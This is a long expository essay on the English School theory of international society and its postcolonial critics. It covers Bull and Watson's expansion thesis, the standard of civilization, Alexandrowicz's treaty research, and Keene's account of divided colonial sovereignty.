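# The expansion of international society and its postcolonial critics

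## What an international society is

An international society is a group of states that regard themselves as bound by common rules in their dealings with one another and take part in common institutions, such as diplomacy and international law. Scholars of international relations use the term to explain how states keep some order among themselves without a government above them. Almost every state today belongs to a single worldwide society, whose members have the same formal rights. No such society existed in 1800. The states of Europe had an international society among themselves, and other regions had their own arrangements. Over the next hundred years, European governments brought much of the rest of the world under their rule or under treaties written in their favour.

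Scholars disagree about how international society became global. In the older account, a society of states formed in Europe and grew until it included everyone else. Postcolonial critics, who study what colonial rule left behind in law, politics and scholarship, reply that European states had been running an unequal order beyond Europe all along, and that nobody can understand the society of equals apart from that order. Both sides largely use the older account's vocabulary, so this section begins with it.

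### The British Committee and the English School

Most of the theory of international society comes from the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a discussion group of historians, theologians, diplomats and students of international relations. About eight people met on two or three weekends a year, usually in an Oxford or Cambridge college, with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Systems of States* (2009), a member recalls that the historian Herbert Butterfield and the international relations scholar Martin Wight founded the committee in the late 1950s; Basu Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization*, dates it from 1954 to 1985. Hedley Bull, an Australian known for his writing on arms control, became its leading theorist. He and Adam Watson, a former British ambassador to Cuba, edited its best-known work, *The Expansion of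 International Society* (1984). The name "English School" came from outside the group, and Kaczmarska (2017), in *International Society*, traces the name's success to a hostile article that recommended closing the school down. The school's members now work mostly in Britain, northern Europe and the Commonwealth.

### System and society

Bull set out the central distinction, between an international system and an international society, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). States form an international system when they are in regular contact and interact enough to make "the behaviour of each a necessary element in the calculations of the other" (quoted in *Hedley Bull, states systems and international societies*, 2009). Even two states that do nothing but plan wars against each other form a system. States form an international society, which is one kind of international system, only if they also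 recognize some common interests and values, think of themselves as subject to common rules, and run common institutions together.

The Habsburgs and the Ottomans in the sixteenth century show what contact without shared rules might look like. An Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1529, and Habsburg rulers had to consider what the sultan would do whenever they planned a campaign in Italy or Germany. Yet neither court saw the two as belonging to one community under one law. Bull put Turkey among the states that were part of a European-dominated international system before they were part of international society.

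The example is not clear-cut. France allied itself with the sultan in the 1530s, Venice kept a resident envoy in Constantinople, and the Habsburgs signed truces with the Ottomans. People who sign truces and expect them to hold already share at least one rule. Kaczmarska reports that in 2004 Barry Buzan, a later member of the school, took the radical position that all dealings between states are social to some degree. He replaced Bull's two categories with a spectrum and dropped the concept of an international system altogether. If the line between system and society is blurred, the date on which an outsider "entered" international society depends partly on where the historian draws the line.

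Bull was arguing against the many contemporaries who thought that anarchy, the absence of a common government over states, disproved the existence of any society among them. The first generation of the English School answered that this argument rests on a "domestic analogy", the assumption that relations between states must resemble the internal arrangements of a single state to count as orderly. Charles Manning, Bull's head of department at the London School of Economics, held that relations between states took on a social character because leaders and diplomats shared the assumption that these relations were social and kept acting as though they were.

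Bull's claim was also more modest than its reputation. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, points out that Bull treated international society as only one element in the relations of states, alongside war and the struggle for power and alongside loyalties and conflicts that cross borders. Bull thought it had "only a precarious foothold" in the world of the 1970s. The constant wars between European states are therefore no objection to his account, which allowed for them.

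A more serious difficulty is that Bull defined international society as a society *of states*. He recognized a wider political world in which traders, missionaries, migrants and mercenaries had helped to connect the continents, but he judged that states were what mattered for order. Basu Mellish argues that this leaves out some of the main actors. The English East India Company and its Dutch counterpart were among the principal instruments of colonial rule, but they were private corporations with interests separate from those of any government. On his account, their agents were the first to bring European and non-European societies into contact.

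### The five institutions

Bull used "institutions" to mean lasting sets of habits and practices, and he named five. Diplomacy is one of them, but the United Nations is not, because it is an organization. Institutions serve a few goals that he thought any social life requires: limits on violence, respect for agreements, and some security of possession.

The balance of power, a distribution of power in which no one state can dominate the rest, keeps any member from conquering the others and turning the society into an empire. International law supplies the rules of coexistence, including who counts as a member and what members owe one another. Diplomacy gives governments a standing way to pass messages and bargain, through envoys whom each side agrees not to harm. Bull included war because states use force to uphold their rules and to stop a would-be conqueror, though he knew that war can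 also wreck the society it is supposed to protect. In great-power management, the strongest states claim special rights and responsibilities, settle crises among themselves and use their power to direct smaller states.

That last institution is hard to reconcile with the idea of a society of equals, as the English School recognized. Wight observed that the European states had proclaimed the equality of states and then modified it by creating a class of great powers. There was thus inequality among members from early on, but the critics are mostly concerned with the position of polities that were not members at all.

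Members of the school also disagree about how much a society of states can require of its members. Pluralists hold that states differ too much in their values to agree on more than rules for coexistence, chiefly respect for one another's sovereignty. They value such a society because it lets very different political communities live side by side. Solidarists hold that states can agree on some values, above all human rights, and can enforce them collectively. They accept that enforcement may mean overriding a member's sovereignty.

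Bull moved between the two positions. He leaned towards solidarism late in life, but he worried that the emerging worldwide culture favoured the West and that powerful states would enforce shared values selectively. The worry recalls nineteenth-century imperialism, in which European governments also claimed to be upholding universal values when they told other peoples how to govern themselves.

### Who counted as a member

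A state is sovereign when it holds final authority within its territory and answers to no superior outside it. Recognition is the act by which existing states accept that a polity is a state and has a state's rights. If sovereignty is a fact about a polity, recognition merely acknowledges it, but if recognition makes a polity a state in law, existing states decide who is sovereign.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, European and American lawyers held that the existing members of international society decided who else belonged to it. A chapter on the expansion story published by the academic website E-IR cites the legal scholar Ian Brownlie, who says recognition did not depend on "any objective legal criteria". European and American states automatically had legal personality as heirs of Christendom, but lawyers no longer counted as states many non-European polities that Europeans had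 earlier treated as sovereign. Bull himself found some of the results absurd. Taken literally, the doctrine implies that China, Egypt and Persia, which had governed themselves since antiquity, became sovereign only when Europeans admitted them.

Lawyers and diplomats applied a test called the standard of civilization, which nobody ever codified. Gerrit Gong, whose 1984 book first made it a subject of study in the English School, described it as a set of tacit or explicit assumptions that separated states belonging to a supposedly advanced group from the rest. Some of its requirements were fairly concrete: a government able to run the affairs of state, courts independent of the executive, and protection for property. Kaczmarska, following Gong, notes that these requirements had much to do with the safety of Europeans living abroad. She also shows that governments used the standard in different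 ways, to bar some countries from the society, to impose treaties on others, and to justify the outright colonization of still others. Bull conceded that European states did not meet every part of the standard themselves.

The unequal treaties were agreements, usually signed under threat or after defeat, that gave one side privileges the other did not receive in return. After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing with Britain in 1842, opening five ports to British trade and ceding Hong Kong. It gained no matching rights in Britain. Such treaties also commonly granted extraterritorial jurisdiction, which let a foreign state try its own nationals under its own law in another state's territory. A British merchant accused of assault in Shanghai in the 1850s went before the British consul, and the Chinese magistrate had no say.

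Extraterritorial jurisdiction and the standard of civilization reinforced each other. Western governments defended their consular courts by arguing that local justice fell short of the standard, and they reserved the right to decide when it met the standard. A country in this position had enough sovereignty to sign a treaty but could not try a foreigner for theft. Colonized peoples had even less sovereignty. Basu Mellish describes a graded view of sovereignty under which the colonial world received neither recognition nor the protections that came with it. Because there were so many intermediate positions, some critics want to replace the word "expansion" with "stratification" and ask where in the society each polity stood instead of whether it was in or out. Their proposal introduces the concept of hierarchy, in which some polities rank above others in authority, status or rights.

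### Two claims about one history

According to the expansion thesis, international society formed in Europe and became global as its members admitted non-European states. Its defenders can acknowledge conquest and exclusion, which they treat as coming before these states were admitted to an order that Europeans had worked out among themselves.

The critics claim that the European order had both members and subjects from the start. The states that learned to tolerate one another in Europe also ruled other peoples elsewhere, and they argue that neither practice can be understood without the other. In Edward Keene's version, the dual-order thesis, one order promoted toleration among European states while another promoted civilization beyond Europe.

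Bull and Watson agree with their postcolonial critics about many of the events. Both sides accept that there were empires and that Ghana and Japan are now members of international society. Neither a catalogue of colonial wars nor the membership list of the United Nations can therefore settle the dispute, and other kinds of evidence are more useful.

Timing is one way to judge between the expansion thesis and its critics. The expansion thesis is stronger if European states developed resident embassies, sovereign equality and a balance of power before their dealings overseas mattered much, or without reference to them. The critics are on firmer ground if lawyers and governments were shaping those rules while they decided what they might do to non-Europeans. Bull and Watson's own account partly supports the critics, since it describes the growth of European international society and the expansion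 of Europe as simultaneous processes that affected each other.

It also matters how European governments explained the difference between their conduct in Europe and elsewhere. A government might have respected its neighbour's independence in Europe and overridden a ruler's independence in Asia in the same year. This would fit a single set of rules imperfectly applied if officials treated the second act as a lapse or a regrettable necessity, but two separate orders if they defended each act as correct for its region.

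The terms of entry also bear on whether exclusion was provisional, as the expansion thesis requires. A fixed test that admitted whoever passed it on equal terms would suggest that it was, while a test that changed whenever a candidate came close to passing would suggest that the members had a use for outsiders. The candidates' own behaviour is harder to interpret. Ottoman, Japanese and Chinese officials soon had Western textbooks of international law translated, and they cited the rules against the Europeans. This shows that people who had not written the rules could use them, which supports the expansion thesis, but it equally shows that they had to fight for what the rules supposedly offered.

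Until the nineteenth century, Europeans in Asia mostly traded and made agreements as equals, and sometimes as subordinates, because they lacked the power to do anything else. Postcolonial states later drew on this history, as Bull and Watson acknowledged, when they spoke of their "re-admission" to a general international society of states and peoples whose independence others had wrongfully denied. If they are right, "admission" is the wrong word. But the same history also fits poorly with the critics' claim that the order had subjects *from the start*, at least in Asia, where systematic exclusion came late. In Mexico and Peru, exclusion began with the Spanish conquest in the sixteenth century.

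## Bull and Watson's account of expansion

*The Expansion of International Society* is a collection of essays by 23 authors, edited by Bull and Watson, who also wrote its introduction and conclusion. Watson was a historian and a diplomat. His old teacher, Butterfield, invited him onto the British Committee in 1959 to bring in the Foreign Office's view, and Watson chaired it from 1973 to 1978 (Costa Buranelli, *Beyond the pendulum*, 2023). The committee had first hoped to compare the international societies of many periods and continents, but this seemed too large a job, so its members turned to the growth of the European one. The book's European focus was therefore partly a matter of convenience.

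The editors never state their argument in one place. Richard Little, a former chair of the British International Studies Association, pieced together what he calls the "standard account" in E-IR's *Reassessing the Expansion of the International Society* and again in a longer chapter for E-IR. Carried through to the end of the colonial empires, it has four premises:

1. Over several centuries a distinctive society of states formed in Europe, with permanent diplomatic missions, a body of international law and a deliberate balance of power. Other regions had some of these practices, but only Europe had the full set.
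2. European trade, settlement and conquest joined the regions of the world into one international system.
3. Non-European states entered international society by accepting its rules and institutions, once the existing members judged that they had done so.
4. Decolonization turned the remaining colonies into recognized states and made membership universal.

If all four hold, today's worldwide society is the European one with more members. The argument also depends on Bull's distinction between system and society, because on this account outsiders dealt regularly with Europeans long before sharing any rules with them. Watson had doubts about that distinction well before the book appeared. In a 1961 committee discussion, he supported the view that all regular dealings require rules, using the example of governments on earth dealing with a community of men on the moon. If he was right, Europeans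 and Asians who had traded for three centuries already shared some rules, and it is hard to say what society the Asians were outside.

### The four parts of the book

Watson's chapter on Europe starts in the Middle Ages, when Latin Christendom was one regional society among several. Bull and Watson regarded the Arab-Islamic world, India, China and the Mongols and Tartars of the steppe as suzerain systems, in which one ruler claimed authority over the rest. Various European rulers sought the same position, but all failed. Much of the first premise rests on this contrast, since rulers who cannot command one another have a reason to work out rules for dealing as equals. But the contrast oversimplifies eighteenth-century India, where the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad fought and allied with one another much as European states did, whatever respect they still showed the Mughal emperor.

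Other chapters in the opening part explain why Europeans took so long to rule the places they could reach. The military historian Michael Howard writes that Europeans controlled the oceans from the sixteenth century but, outside Mexico and Peru, could not get far inland. Steamships later took them up the rivers of Africa and China, and railways took them where there were no rivers. Howard thought that European medicine mattered even more than quick-firing guns. Patrick O'Brien, an economic historian, doubts that a worldwide economic system existed until freight rates collapsed in the nineteenth century. This evidence suggests that a single global system formed some three hundred years after Columbus's voyages.

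The second part follows non-European states as they enter international society. Gong writes on China and Hidemi Suganami on Japan. Russia is an earlier model, and Howard says its rulers imitated the Europeans to compete with them. Bull and Watson wanted these chapters to show that outsiders acted for themselves. They worried that too much attention to European power would make everyone else seem passive.

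The word "entry" understates what these governments went through, since they had to change their domestic laws to gain full international rights. Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review of this volume and of Gong's book, lists what the standard covered in its most developed form. It included permanent diplomatic channels, the laws of war, and domestic matters, where Europeans objected to polygamy, slavery and the burning of widows. Linklater (2010), in *The English School Conception of International Society*, adds that most of the people who devised the standard expected candidates to need several decades to meet it, and in some cases many centuries.

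The third part covers the challenge to Western dominance, with Bull writing on the revolt against the West and R. J. Vincent on racial equality. Its main point is that states which accepted the rules kept trying to change them. The last and shortest part is about whether international society had outgrown the agreement that held it together. Bull and Watson write that expansion may have worn away the consensus on which any international society depends, or that the old European order may have developed into a universal one that no bloc dominated.

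Bull and Watson's contributors disagreed about whether states would share a common culture. Adda Bozeman thought that the period of Western rules was over and that Western diplomats would have to work in a world with no common culture, as they had before the nineteenth century. Ronald Dore separated universal values from local ones and saw a world culture emerging. He also noticed that much of diplomacy consists of Western middle-class manners, which gives people who grew up with committee meetings and drinks parties an advantage at the United Nations.

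Bull and Watson's own conclusion was closer to Dore's. Linklater finds two moods in their discussion: relief that the new states had mostly accepted sovereign equality, and a sense that former colonies had real claims to racial, economic and cultural justice and that Western governments now owed them more than legal independence. The editors attributed the disorder of the 1980s mainly to the ideological divisions left by the Russian Revolution, the two world wars, rapid technological change and nuclear weapons, and did not blame the new states for it.

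In the conclusion, the editors admit that much of the world lived under states that were states "only by courtesy". Prott complains that the volume has no serious treatment of statehood. This omission matters because universal membership is a lesser achievement if many of the new members could not govern or defend their territory. In that case, decolonization made a legal status universal, but it is unclear how far it also spread the society's working institutions.

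### The editors against the standard account

Bull described the story of a European society that gradually let everyone in as a "standard European view", and he did not simply adopt it. He complained that it was absurd to date Chinese or Persian sovereignty from admission, but he did not pursue the full implications. If China was sovereign all along, its "entry" was a change in how Europeans classified it, and we learn more about European opinion than about China from the date of entry.

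The editors also argued that expansion abroad and institutions at home shaped each other, and denied that Europeans had perfected their institutions before exporting them. Little points out, though, that they never worked this idea through and illustrated it only for the later stages. The clearest case is from the nineteenth century, when European lawyers who had once thought of the members of international society as Christian states increasingly wrote of "modern civilised states" while deciding which Asian and African polities to leave out.

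Little gives this change of self-image more weight than steam or guns. Better ships and railways, he argues, could simply have increased trade and diplomacy between states that already recognized one another. That is possible, but the new technology also made conquest easier around the time Europeans began to think it justified, so we cannot observe what either change would have done alone.

The Third World claim of re-admission holds that Asian and African polities had once belonged to a general international society and that Europeans later expelled them from it without right. Bull and Watson partly accepted the first point. Between 1500 and 1800, they wrote, there was a "loose Eurasian system or quasi-system" in which European states tried to deal with Asian ones "on the basis of moral and legal equality". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A quasi-system is less than a system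 and much less than a society, but rulers can be legal equals only under some law that covers them both. In Little's view, which resolves the difficulty in favour of the Third World states, a global international society was starting to form, and Europeans destroyed it in the nineteenth century.

A reviewer in the American conservative magazine Chronicles praised Bull and Watson for acknowledging Europe's impact on the world, but observed that their approval of Western expansion was heavily qualified and mostly confined to the years before 1800.

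### Alexandrowicz and the treaties

The best evidence for re-admission comes from C. H. Alexandrowicz (1902–75), a Polish-British lawyer who did much of his historical work at the University of Madras, soon after Indian independence. He studied the treaties that European powers made with Asian rulers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. He wrote papers on Mughal sovereignty, on a treaty between Persia and the Dutch, and on clauses in South Asian treaties that discriminated between the parties' trading rivals. Wilhelm Grewe disagreed with his conclusions in *Vom europäischen zum universellen Völkerrecht* ("From European to Universal International Law", 1982), but accepted that he had proved that an astonishingly dense network of treaties existed.

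Membership can be inferred from treaties because only a party with legal standing can bind itself by one. A European crown that signed a treaty with an Asian ruler, and expected him to keep it, therefore treated him as having that standing. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1960, in a dispute between India and Portugal over Portugal's right of passage from the coast to its inland enclaves. The court held that an old agreement between the Portuguese crown and the Maratha ruler was a valid treaty. It also found that the Marathas had granted the Portuguese king only revenue from the villages concerned and had kept sovereignty for themselves.

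Alexandrowicz concluded that the standard account had the direction of change backwards. Before 1800, he argued, the law of nations rested on natural law, principles thought to bind everyone through reason, and a sultan had rights under it without needing European approval. In the nineteenth century lawyers turned to positivism, the doctrine that law consists of rules that states have laid down or agreed to. Positivists treated international law as the product of a group of European states that could decide whom to recognize as members. In his view, a universal society had therefore shrunk to a regional one, and decolonization made it universal again. In *Doctrinal Aspects of the Universality of the Law of Nations*, Alexandrowicz (1961) traced the first signs of this shrinking to the later eighteenth century, when some writers began to describe the states of Europe as a legally organized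 community.

Alexandrowicz had a Polish precedent in mind. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between them in the eighteenth century, and no Polish state governed the country again until 1918. Alexandrowicz held that Polish statehood had continued in law throughout, and he said the same of Ceylon and Madagascar under colonial rule. On this view, independence returns sovereignty to a state that never lost its title to it, which is what "re-admission" means. David Armitage and Jennifer Pitts, in *'This Modern Grotius'*, their introduction to his collected papers, say that he recognized that the law he studied was complicit in European empire, and that he looked to the law's past for the materials of a more equal order.

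Grewe replied that Alexandrowicz was only half right. Philosophers did write of a law for all mankind, but European governments saw the law of nations as first of all the law of Christian Europe, as the preambles to their peace treaties show until the end of the eighteenth century. Even the philosophers' universal law favored Christians. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez held that Christian princes could go to war for a people whose pagan king prevented them from becoming Christians, but he denied the Turkish sultan the same right to fight for a people who wanted to become Muslims.

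Practice also differed by region. European governments traditionally dealt with the Ottomans, Persia and China as equals, though without applying all their own rules, and they signed treaties in the East Indies. In the Americas, they treated land as open to the first Christian power to arrive. When Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, he excluded territory that already belonged to his own subjects or to another Christian prince, but made no such exception for the people who lived there. The term "re-admission" therefore fits Persia's history much better than Peru's.

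Benjamin Straumann raises a different objection, about motive. In a preface to Alexandrowicz's *The Law of Nations in Global History* (2017), he calls Alexandrowicz's picture of the early modern order nostalgic, arguing that Europeans accepted equality in Asia only because they were too weak to do anything else. In Japan, the Dutch put up with humiliating terms for two centuries to keep trading. Straumann is probably right about motive, but his objection is weaker than it seems, because European states also respected one another's independence largely because they could not overcome one another. Bull made the balance of power an institution of international society for that reason. If equality that depends on a balance of strength is good enough in Europe, it ought to count in Asia. Straumann has a stronger case against Alexandrowicz's belief that Asian practice influenced the early work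 of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, a belief that later scholarship has not supported.

Whether a treaty is evidence of equality depends on its terms. According to Travers's *A British Empire by Treaty in Eighteenth-Century India*, the East India Company used treaties from the mid-eighteenth century to subordinate Indian rulers as well as ally with them, and to give its conquests a legal form. Yet the Company's critics in Britain accused it of breaking the law of nations, which makes sense only if they thought Indian rulers had rights under that law.

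Alexandrowicz's evidence refutes the idea that Asian states first acquired legal standing in the nineteenth century. It does not establish a Eurasian international society in Bull's full sense, which requires institutions that the members run together. Europeans and Asians dealt with each other through treaties and envoys, but they had no agreed balance of power and no shared peace congresses like those at which European powers settled their wars.

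### The historical record

Bull and Watson expected readers to object that their history revolved around Europe, and they answered in advance that the Eurocentrism lay in "the historical record itself", not in their perspective. They meant that Europeans did conquer, settle or coerce most of the world, and that reporting this did not mean taking Europe's side. They also admitted that the volume's standpoint was mostly Western.

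The defence works well for the century after the First Opium War, when a few European governments decided a great deal for everyone else. It is much weaker for the three centuries before that, when, by the editors' own account, Europeans in Asia had to fit in with other people's rules. Putting Europe at the centre of those earlier centuries is a choice of perspective, and the historical record also includes the Maratha and Persian treaties.

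Some of the criticism is unfair to Bull personally. Linklater points out that Bull knew international society worked largely to the advantage of the powerful, and that he wanted international law to include non-Western ideas. This answers a charge of complacency but leaves open whether he and Watson chose the right history to tell.

### A society of empires

Little is a sympathetic reader, but his central criticism is that Bull and Watson's volume never analyses Europe as a society of empires. The leading members of European international society, Spain, Portugal, the Dutch Republic, France and England, were empires from the start, or "empire-states", a term he takes from Armitage. Colonizing had begun inside Europe long before Columbus, and Latin Christendom nearly doubled in size between 930 and 1350. Wight had briefly discussed systems made up of empires, but all his examples had vanished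 before Christendom existed. The omission from the volume is odder because both editors admired the historian A. H. L. Heeren, who put the colonies at the centre of his account of the European states system.

Little blames assumptions that almost all scholars shared at the time. They believed that a society of sovereign states emerged from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and later spread, and they followed nineteenth-century national historians in treating nation-states and empires as opposites. A scholar who starts from these assumptions will include Britain's parliament in the history of the state but not its rule in Bengal.

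If Little is right, the first premise misdescribes the members, and decolonization also looks different from the standard account, in which international society stayed as it was and admitted newcomers. Algeria was legally part of France until 1962, so its independence created a new member and reduced an existing one, France, to something closer to a nation-state. India is even harder to fit into a theory in which polities are first outside the society and then inside it, because it belonged to the League of Nations from 1920 while still a British possession.

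*The Historical Expansion of International Society*, an encyclopedia article, reports the criticism that colonialism was a core institution of European international society and that the classical story leaves it out. Colonialism seems to fit Bull's own definition of an institution as a lasting set of habits and practices, since European governments practised colonial rule for four centuries and developed rules among themselves about who could claim what.

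Little may be too generous to the book, because he draws the subtler argument mostly from the introduction and from remarks scattered through the chapters, while the volume's structure follows the standard account. Its second part is about the "entry" of non-European states, and Gong and Suganami use the same word in their chapter titles, so readers had some reason to take the standard account from the book.

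### What the account explains

Bull and Watson's account is strongest on the form of the modern order. Diplomats everywhere now work with resident embassies, written treaties and the legal equality of states, which reached most of the world in their European versions. Older Asian arrangements did not survive as rivals. Chinese governments gave up the claim to stand above other rulers and came to insist on sovereign equality, which one would not expect from a history of European domination alone.

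The account also explains why Japanese, Ottoman and Chinese officials studied European law and reorganized their governments to meet its requirements. They wanted a definite legal status and understood its value. These officials are hard to place in a history that divides the world into rulers and ruled.

The last step of the account needs an amendment, which Straumann takes from the historian Jörg Fisch. International society became worldwide because European power declined. While Europeans were strong, they kept sovereign equality from applying to most of the world, and once they had weakened, the new states adopted the principle enthusiastically. This fits the fourth premise but conflicts with the idea that members admit candidates who are ready, since few of the colonies that became independent around 1960 had passed any test of readiness.

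Newly independent states adopted the rules of international society even though they had alternatives. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana wanted African states to form a political union, but most of the leaders who founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963 preferred to keep the states they had just acquired. They wrote sovereign equality, non-interference and respect for one another's territory into the organization's charter.

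## Keene's account of two orders

Richard Little complained that Bull and Watson overlooked the empires of Europe's leading states. Edward Keene had already gone further in *Beyond the Anarchical Society* (2002), arguing that those empires formed an international order of their own, which grew up alongside the society of states and worked by different rules. European governments came to recognize one another as equal and independent, but outside Europe they took over some of a ruler's powers, left him the rest, and enforced the rights of individuals, especially to property. Keene concedes that Bull described the European order well, but thinks his account covers only one of the two orders.

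### A different Grotius

Keene's argument begins with Hugo Grotius (1583–1645), a Dutch lawyer whom Bull honoured as an early theorist of international society. In Bull's view, the Peace of Westphalia gave Grotius's idea "concrete expression" three years after his death. Some of what Grotius wrote does not fit a society of independent states, and scholars usually attribute those passages to medieval habit or well-meant hopes for a better world. Keene takes them literally and finds that they match what Europeans did in their colonies.

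Grotius thought that sovereignty could be divided, whereas the French jurist Jean Bodin had argued in 1576 that it must belong entirely to a single holder. A sovereign makes laws, judges cases, raises taxes and declares war, and on Grotius's account different bodies can hold these powers over the same people. A prince and an assembly may share them within one country. One state may also acquire some of another's powers and exercise them on its behalf.

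Grotius had domestic reasons to argue that sovereign authority could be shared. The Dutch provinces had rebelled against Philip II of Spain, and a lawyer could defend them more easily if they had always held some sovereign powers that the king lacked. Blom and Somos (2020) add that Dutch traders already knew several overlapping bodies of law in the sixteenth century, so Grotius did not need to learn from the East Indies that authority could be shared. He also warned that in an unequal alliance, a much stronger partner tends gradually to usurp the sovereignty of the weaker one.

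Grotius also argued that private persons have rights in the law of nations. He developed this argument as a young man, when the Dutch East India Company asked him to defend the capture of a Portuguese ship, the *Santa Catarina*, by one of its captains off Singapore in 1603. Some shareholders doubted that merchants could lawfully take the ship's valuable cargo. Grotius answered that a person who has been wronged may use force where no court can give redress, so even a merchant's private war can be just. In 1609 he published one chapter of this defence as *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"). According to Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas*, the Spanish took it as an attack on the foundations of their overseas empire, while the English and Scots worried about their fishing rights.

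The other part of this argument concerns land. In his main work, *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* ("On the Law of War and Peace", 1625), Grotius wrote that a people should let foreigners settle on ground it leaves uncultivated, and that foreigners may even take such ground, though the people keep sovereignty over it. Ownership of the soil and authority over the territory can therefore belong to different parties, and a settler can own a farm that the country's ruler never sold him.

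Keene calls colonial practice a "radical" extension of Grotius's position and doubts that Grotius would have endorsed it without reservation. He does not claim that Grotius wanted one law for Europeans and another for everyone else. *The Long Goodbye* (2010), an article on Grotius's defence of Dutch expansion overseas, is harsher, concluding that Grotius himself helped to set up a separate political order for the Indies, in which officials of the Dutch companies could judge their own disputes and carry out the sentences. One can accept both readings by separating what Grotius wrote from what followed. A rule that permits force wherever there is no court is the same for everybody, but the Company's officials decided that there was no court in the Spice Islands. If the harsher reading is right about the effect, however, the two orders began to separate in Grotius's lifetime, whereas Keene places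 the separation mainly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

In *The Fifty Years' Rift*, a review of the book for historians, David Armitage (2004) admires Keene's reading of Grotius but finds no evidence that anyone in the nineteenth century used Grotius's early ideas of divided sovereignty to justify colonial rule. Keene usually calls the connection an "affinity", which implies resemblance rather than influence. This protects him from the objection, but it means that Grotius supplies only a good vocabulary for describing colonial government, and the evidence that such an order existed has to come from the colonies. Jeffery (2004) argues that the Grotian tradition was historically a moral tradition, not a body of thought about international society. Her argument damages Bull's use of Grotius more than Keene's, but it leaves Keene little reason to keep the label "Grotian" for the order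 he describes.

### Sovereignty in pieces: the Dutch East Indies

Keene's doctoral thesis, *The colonising ethic and modern international society* (1998), traced appropriation and divisible sovereignty through Dutch administration in what is now Indonesia. This division of sovereignty began in the Netherlands, where the Dutch parliament, the States General, chartered the East India Company in 1602 and let it make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers in Asia. Historians now write of "company-states" because a trading firm held these powers.

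In the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, the Company persuaded local leaders to sign contracts promising to sell only to it. The Bandanese kept selling to other merchants. In 1621 the Company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the islands for breach of contract, and his troops killed, starved or deported most of the inhabitants. He then divided the nutmeg groves into plots for Dutch colonists, who used slaves to work them. The Company had acted much as Grotius said a wronged trader could. But it could call the land unoccupied only because it had removed the inhabitants, which Grotius had not argued for.

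On Java the Company moved more slowly. It took sides in the succession wars of Mataram, the island's main kingdom, and took territory and privileges in return for its help. In 1755 it oversaw the division of the remaining kingdom between two courts, at Surakarta and Yogyakarta. Their rulers kept their titles and most of their authority over their subjects, while the Company gained a say in who succeeded them and whom they dealt with abroad.

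The Dutch state took over the Company's possessions around 1800 and kept this way of governing. Elsewhere on Java, aristocrats known as regents remained in office, each alongside a Dutch official called the resident. The government instructed the resident to treat the regent as a younger brother. From 1830, under the Cultivation System, villages had to set aside part of their land for coffee, sugar or indigo and deliver the crop to the government at a fixed price. The regents passed on the orders and received a percentage. Peasants thus owed obedience to a Javanese lord who took his instructions from a Dutch official. In 1870 the government declared that any land nobody could prove they owned belonged to the state, and it offered planters leases of up to 75 years on it.

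The best evidence for divisible sovereignty comes from the other islands, where the Dutch signed long contracts with local rulers that listed which powers belonged to the ruler and which to the colonial government. Around 1900 they began to replace these with the Short Declaration, in which a ruler acknowledged Dutch sovereignty, gave up foreign relations and promised to obey any order the government issued. More than 250 rulers still governed their own subjects in the last decades of Dutch rule, but contracts no longer showed which powers were theirs. Grotius had predicted roughly this outcome for unequal alliances.

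### India and the American West

British officials in India stated the theory more openly than the Dutch did. In 1864 Henry Maine, a legal historian who was then legal adviser to the government of India, wrote a minute on Kathiawar, a peninsula with some two hundred small states that the British wanted to police. Keene quotes its central claim, that "sovereignty has always been regarded as divisible". Maine added that independence could not be divided, so India contained sovereigns of every grade but only one independent power, the British government.

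Maine was arguing for his employer, so the minute shows what officials found useful rather than what all lawyers believed. Its usefulness is clear in Mysore, where the British took over the administration in 1831, citing misgovernment, and ran the state for fifty years. In 1881 they handed it back to an Indian prince on written conditions that limited his army and gave them a voice in his laws. Keene remarks that a British diplomat would have found it inconceivable to claim any sovereign power over the French, while his colleague in the colonial service thought it perfectly proper to take such a power from an Indian prince, even despite a treaty.

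The United States combined the two Grotian ideas. Under an ordinance of 1787, Congress surveyed and governed the land north-west of the Ohio River, sold plots to settlers, and promised that each district could become a state on equal terms once it had 60,000 free inhabitants. Settlers could therefore expect to move from dependence to equality, while Native nations became dependent. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Native nations could occupy their land but sell it only to the federal government, and in 1831 it described them as "domestic dependent nations", a status that left them some powers of self-government under federal supremacy.

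The American case supports Keene on sovereignty more than on land. *European Colonial Law and Appropriation Practices in the Americas* notes that colonists seldom applied John Locke's argument about cultivation, although scholars commonly treat his account of labour and property as the main justification for colonizing America. The United States mostly acquired land through treaties, many of them coerced, with Native nations. Officials would not have needed treaties if they had believed that unfarmed land was free to take.

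Armitage lists Latin America, Australia and much of Africa as other places that the theory fits poorly. British governments made no treaties with Aboriginal peoples in Australia. When a settler, John Batman, produced one in 1835 for land around what is now Melbourne, the governor declared it void, saying the land belonged to the Crown. The British were not dividing sovereignty there, because they recognized no Aboriginal sovereign. Armitage fairly adds that the rival idea, a single undivided sovereignty, does not describe European empires either. Keene's account is therefore best taken as a description of indirect rule, which was common in Asia and parts of Africa, and as only a partial description of settler colonies.

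### The historians of the states system

Keene also explains why scholars came to describe modern order as a system of equal and independent states when, by his account, so much of the world lived under divided sovereignty. He traces the picture to conservative historians who wrote during the wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon. The most important was A. H. L. Heeren, a professor at Göttingen, whose history of the European states system first appeared in 1809. Göttingen then belonged to a satellite kingdom ruled by Napoleon's brother, and Heeren was describing a Europe of independent states when most of the continent was not organized that way.

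Describing Europe as a system whose members had kept one another free for centuries was politically useful, because it implied that Napoleon's empire was an aberration and that the coalitions against him were defending the old constitution of Europe. The French diplomat Alexandre d'Hauterive had argued in 1800 that this constitution had collapsed before the Revolution because of the ambitions of France's rivals. Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian publicist, answered that the Revolution had destroyed it. Heeren's English translators called their edition a history of the system down to its "re-establishment" on the fall of Napoleon.

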